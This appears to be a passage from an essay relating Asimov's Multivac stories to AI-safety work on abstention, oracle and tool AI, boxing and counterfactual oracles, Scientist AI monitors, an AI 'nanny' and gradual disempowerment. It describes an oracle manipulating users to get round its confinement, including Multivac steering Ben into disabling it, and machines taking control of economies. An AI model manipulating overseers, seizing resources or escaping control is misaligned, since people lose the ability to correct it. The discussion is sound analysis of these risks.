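The researchers propose telling models the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point, declining earns none and a wrong answer loses three, a model with 75 per cent confidence breaks even by answering, because 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. It should answer only when its confidence is higher than that.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of 2025 on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, with penalties for wrong answers. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose. But under scoring equivalent to a loss of three or nine points per error, all four scored lower than a machine that always printed Multivac's reply, "INSUFFICIENT DATA FOR MEANINGFUL ANSWER."

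Getting a model to print such a reply is easy. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, added one line to the instructions for twelve versions of small, publicly available models, telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The share of questions they declined rose from 20 to 91 per cent, but raising the required confidence from 50 to 90 per cent barely changed it. When they had to answer, the same models answered 35 to 61 per cent of questions correctly, so under the new instruction they must have declined many they could have answered correctly.

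Adell's question may also be unusually easy to decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that have no definite answer. The models did best when nobody knew the answer, and some were nearly perfect on one set of such questions. They did much worse when a question left out essential information, such as one asking how much of a drug to give a dog without stating the dog's weight. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning cut the rate at which models rightly declined by 24 per cent on average. A model of that period might therefore have answered Adell much as Multivac does, but still recommended a dose without knowing the dog's weight.

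## How writers on AI risk use Multivac

Writers on AI risk rarely mention Multivac. They have argued at length about machines like it, both those that only answer questions and those that run everything, but usually without mentioning Asimov. The few references to Multivac are short and mostly concern "The Last Question" or "Franchise".

### Writers who name Multivac or its stories

A user called toonalfrink shared "The Last Question" on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI risk write. The post, *Isaac Asimov: The Last Question* (2021), says that a group read the story at the "rationalist solstice" in the Netherlands, a gathering of the community that grew up around the website LessWrong. In it, toonalfrink calls the story the only one they know that is both spiritual and transhumanist (in favour of using technology to overcome human limits).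 Michael Huang commented that the story shows what could happen "if everything goes right with AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the mental work people do) but leaves out everything that could go wrong.

The literary scholar Aaron Jaffe (2019) treats Multivac as a forerunner of the search engine in *There Is Yet Insufficient Data for a Meaningful Answer*, a chapter of his book *Spoiler Alert*. His subject is how anyone finds anything in an enormous mass of information. He credits Multivac with "oracle-like analysis", but he contrasts it with the "glorified space nanny", the ship's computer that keeps passengers alive. Some accounts of Multivac wrongly cite him as calling it both an "oracle" and a "nanny" in the sense used in debates about AI control. Jaffe also reports that WolframAlpha, a website that computes answers from expert-checked data, gave Multivac's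 "insufficient data" reply to the question about entropy, which he takes as a sign that its programmers knew their science fiction.

The most substantial use of Multivac is political. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) examines software that tries to work out what a group wants. In some recent versions, a language model predicts how each participant would rate statements about a policy, and the software uses these predictions to choose a statement for the whole group. The paper presents "Franchise" as the extreme case of a long search for perfect knowledge of public opinion, and leaves open whether "Multivac-like systems" will gradually come to dominate the world.

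Revel and Pénigaud argue that the public has no single will to measure. What people want depends partly on how they are asked and whose arguments they have heard, so different reasonable methods will produce different results. If they are right, there is reason to distrust Multivac's elections even with complete data on everyone, because the computer would still have to choose among several defensible answers. Revel and Pénigaud would therefore let such systems help people understand one another, but not make binding decisions.

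Writers arguing about AI still cite Asimov, but often for his Three Laws of Robotics rather than for Multivac. In September 2026 the investor Tyler Winklevoss wrote that AI companies could "hardcode Asimov's Laws of Robotics into their models today". Novak (2026), in *Noted Brain Genius Tyler Winklevoss Thinks Isaac Asimov Already Solved the AI Apocalypse*, replied that this would not solve every potential problem. Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) was more favorable to the laws but suggested that they may need updating. A Deseret News article (2026) discussed "The Evitable Conflict" instead. That story is awkward for Winklevoss's proposal because, if Susan Calvin is right, the Machines take control of the world's economy by following the First Law.

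### Whether answering questions requires goals

The people who argued about oracles and all-managing machines were not writing about Multivac, so the comparisons with Asimov's stories from here on are this report's own.

LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name "oracle AI" and describes the idea as a regularly proposed way to make a superintelligence safe. The idea is attractive because a machine with no means of acting could do little damage, and would have no motive to do any if it also had no goals.

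Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and was one of the first people to work full-time on AI risk, rejected the second half of this. His *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) argues that an AI needs goals "in order to decide how to think". The right answer to a hard question is one of a vast number of possible outputs, nearly all of them useless. To find it, the AI has to choose efficient methods, acquire the information it lacks and, if it isn't yet intelligent enough, improve its own code. The AI must judge each choice by whether it helps to produce an answer. Answering is therefore a goal, and these steps are subgoals.

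Yudkowsky thinks people overlook this because answering feels effortless. Someone who replies "7:30" when asked the time doesn't notice wanting anything. But they did want to answer, and they could answer only because they had bought a watch and learned to turn their head to look at it.

"The Last Question" fits Yudkowsky's account closely, since its machines pursue all three of his subgoals. When Man orders the Cosmic AC to "collect additional data", it has already been doing so for a hundred billion years. No earlier scene contains such an order, so the machines seem to have started collecting simply because they had a question they couldn't answer. They also redesign themselves, and the last one compares every piece of data with every other.

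Man's order also sets no limit on how much energy the machine may use or whom it may disturb. Nearly all the stars have burned out by then, and people are saving energy. A machine that cared only about the answer would have good reason to take that energy. The Cosmic AC helps people save it instead, so it must care about something besides the question.

The doubtful step in Yudkowsky's argument is from searching hard for an answer to acting on the outside world. A chess program finds good moves among an enormous number of bad ones, but it never tries to get a faster processor, because it searches only through moves. Yudkowsky anticipates a dispute over the word "goal" and says that powerful optimisation has to be present whatever people call it. That is true, but the danger depends on what the AI can optimise. The Cosmic AC has to go out and study the universe, which an oracle working from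 a fixed collection of data would not need to do.

One proposed safeguard is to give the AI the goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers, and to count any other effect as infinitely bad. Yudkowsky points out that a running computer always has some effect, since even a spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull. If every option has some probability p of causing a forbidden effect, however small, then the expected value of each is p × (−∞) = −∞. The AI then has no basis for preferring one option to another.

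A finite penalty would avoid that problem, but someone would still have to define which effects count. Yudkowsky doubts that a superintelligence would divide the world into the same objects and events as its programmers do. He says that building an oracle involves much the same problem as building what he calls a Friendly AI, which would share human values. *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (Muehlhauser 2012) considers advisors, question-answerers and predictors separately and similarly concludes that many of the proposals are either unsafe or as difficult as Friendly AI.

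### Manipulation through answers

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked how people could control an oracle, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Locking the computer away does not remove the danger, because it has to communicate with people and may be able to talk them into doing things for it.

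In Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World", Ben Manners asks Multivac how to help his father and unwittingly follows its directions for disabling the computer.

One precaution in the 2012 paper is to reset the oracle after each answer and erase its record of the conversation, so that it can't manipulate someone over a series of conversations or gradually learn how its questioners think. This would make Multivac's plot harder, because Multivac first has to get Joseph Manners arrested and then has to recognise his son's question as the opening it was waiting for. But Multivac also keeps a file on every person, and those files would work as a memory after a reset. Erasing them too would leave it unable to predict crimes.

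Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two more designs in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). A *low-bandwidth oracle* can give only a very small amount of information, for example by picking from a short list that people wrote in advance. With a list of eight ways to help a prisoner, Multivac could have sent Ben only three bits of information (2³ = 8), far too little to guide him past the guards to a particular lever. It also could not have suggested anything that the people who wrote the list hadn't thought of.

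A *counterfactual oracle* answers questions as if nobody will read its answers. At random, an automatic system hides some answers from everyone, waits to see what happens and scores the oracle on their accuracy. Answers that people read earn no score, so the oracle can't raise its score by influencing its readers.

This design would suit the Central Board of Corrections, which needs to know what crimes people will commit if nobody steps in. But if the system hid the list on one day in a hundred, officers would have no warnings on three or four days a year, and crimes they might have prevented would go ahead. The design also works only if the oracle's goal is a high score, whereas Asimov's Multivac wants to die.

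### Tool AI and Scientist AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended a different kind of harmless machine in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, posted on LessWrong in May 2012. The Singularity Institute was the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked. Karnofsky distinguished *tools* from *agents*. Both can calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the result to the user, who decides what to do.

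Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which is much better than any driver at planning a route but has no goal of making anyone take it. The driver can inspect the route, compare it with others or ignore it. He thought Yudkowsky's argument about goals was too vague to show why a much more intelligent program couldn't work the same way.

By this standard, the Multivac that Ben consults is a bad tool. It gives him a list of steps without explaining their purpose or likely results. A proper tool would have told him what the lever did. But a route is unusually easy to check, because drivers know what roads are and mostly want to arrive quickly. A plan to cure a disease or reorganise an economy could have thousands of consequences, and the software would have to pick out the few its users would want to know about. Yudkowsky raises this problem in his 2008 post when he asks whether an oracle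 would share its users' values well enough to warn them "if anything of value is lost".

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, revived the idea of a machine without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part produces theories that could account for the data, and another answers questions by weighing those theories by their probability. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts that a drug will work, the answer should be about 50 per cent. Such a system would express its uncertainty more usefully than Multivac, which only says that its data are insufficient.

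Bengio and his colleagues also want to use a Scientist AI to guard other AIs. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and the system would block the action if the estimate was too high. This answers the complaint that a machine without goals is no protection against other people's machines. But someone could still turn the Scientist AI itself into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly asks it which step would best achieve some aim and then takes that step.

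Developers have done much the same with chatbots. Quillette (2024) described ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, as an oracle in Bostrom's sense. A year later OpenAI introduced custom versions that could trigger actions in other software, which the article classed as "genies", Bostrom's word for AIs that carry out commands. James Yu's *Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (2026), published on his website, notes that only a few years separated the first popular chatbots from agents that make original discoveries in mathematics. Yu found no work from before 2017 that clearly predicted this sequence. None of the five works he ranks highest is by Asimov, and all five score zero for predicting that AI would make research discoveries, although Multivac makes them regularly.

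People give an agent a task instead of a question. The model chooses a step, such as searching the web or running a program. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. This can go on for hundreds of steps before a person looks at the work. Multivac needed Ben to travel to Washington and reach for the lever, but an agent has software to act on the model's choices. Nobody has to infer its subgoals from a theory about question-answering either, since an agent that lacks some data openly looks for it.

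This change is largely due to speed. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post predicted in 2008 that an AI restricted to giving advice would be slow, because it "keeps humans in the loop", and that people who followed a different strategy would overrun its owners. An oracle may still be safer than an agent, but its owners would be slower than competitors who use agents.

### The machine that manages everything

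An essay about Bostrom, quoted on the blog kottke.org in *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?*, asserts that no rational community "would hand over the reins of its civilisation to an AI". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed giving an AI much of that control, at least for a time. His paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012) describes an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of many robots. It would prevent disasters, including the creation of more dangerous AIs, while people worked out how to build a much more intelligent one safely. The singularity is the point when AI begins to advance too fast for people to follow.

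The Multivac of "The Life and Times of Multivac" has similar powers, but it lacks most of the limits that Goertzel wanted.

| | Goertzel's AI nanny | Multivac in the 1975 story |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigning itself | Has a strong inhibition against raising its own intelligence quickly | Grew out of computers that kept improving their own designs |
| Length of rule | Must hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | Has no end date |
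| Public opposition | Avoids actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew of them in advance | Lets people complain, because it considers talk unimportant |
| Mistaken goals | Listens to thoughtful people who think it has misread its goals | Relies on its "own sense of ethics" |

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that building a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel's rule about public opposition illustrates this, because to follow it the nanny would have to work out what billions of people would think about an action they haven't heard of. Multivac has the same job in "Franchise", and in both cases nobody can check the result without a vote. If Revel and Pénigaud are right about public opinion, there may be no definite result to find. The nanny would also control the surveillance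 and the robots, so people would find it very hard to correct a mistake.

People could also lose control without deciding to build any such machine. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less to lose when its citizens are unhappy. Each replacement can be sensible by itself, since an organisation that refuses to use AI may fall behind those that use it. The effects also reinforce one another, because a company that no longer needs many workers can use its wealth to influence the laws that protect them.

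This account does not require any AI to be hostile or disobedient. Many AIs would take their orders from competing companies and governments, and an AI that serves its owner faithfully will help that owner win. One objection is that people could tell obedient AIs to protect human influence, and it is stronger while citizens can still vote to change the rules. How long they will be able to do so is uncertain, because no society has yet replaced most of its workers and officials with AI.

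The old man's history of elections in "Franchise" follows the same pattern, because voting disappears gradually and nobody seizes power. Revel and Pénigaud discuss "Franchise" in an article that also lists gradual disempowerment among the dangers of letting AI speak for the public.

Asimov's version is easier to reverse in one respect, because a single machine holds all the power. In "The Life and Times of Multivac", Ronald Bakst ends its rule by pulling apart one joint in Denver. Kulveit and his colleagues describe many AIs working for many organisations, so there is no single machine to disable. To undo the change, those organisations would have to give up their AIs together, and whichever did so first would be at a disadvantage.
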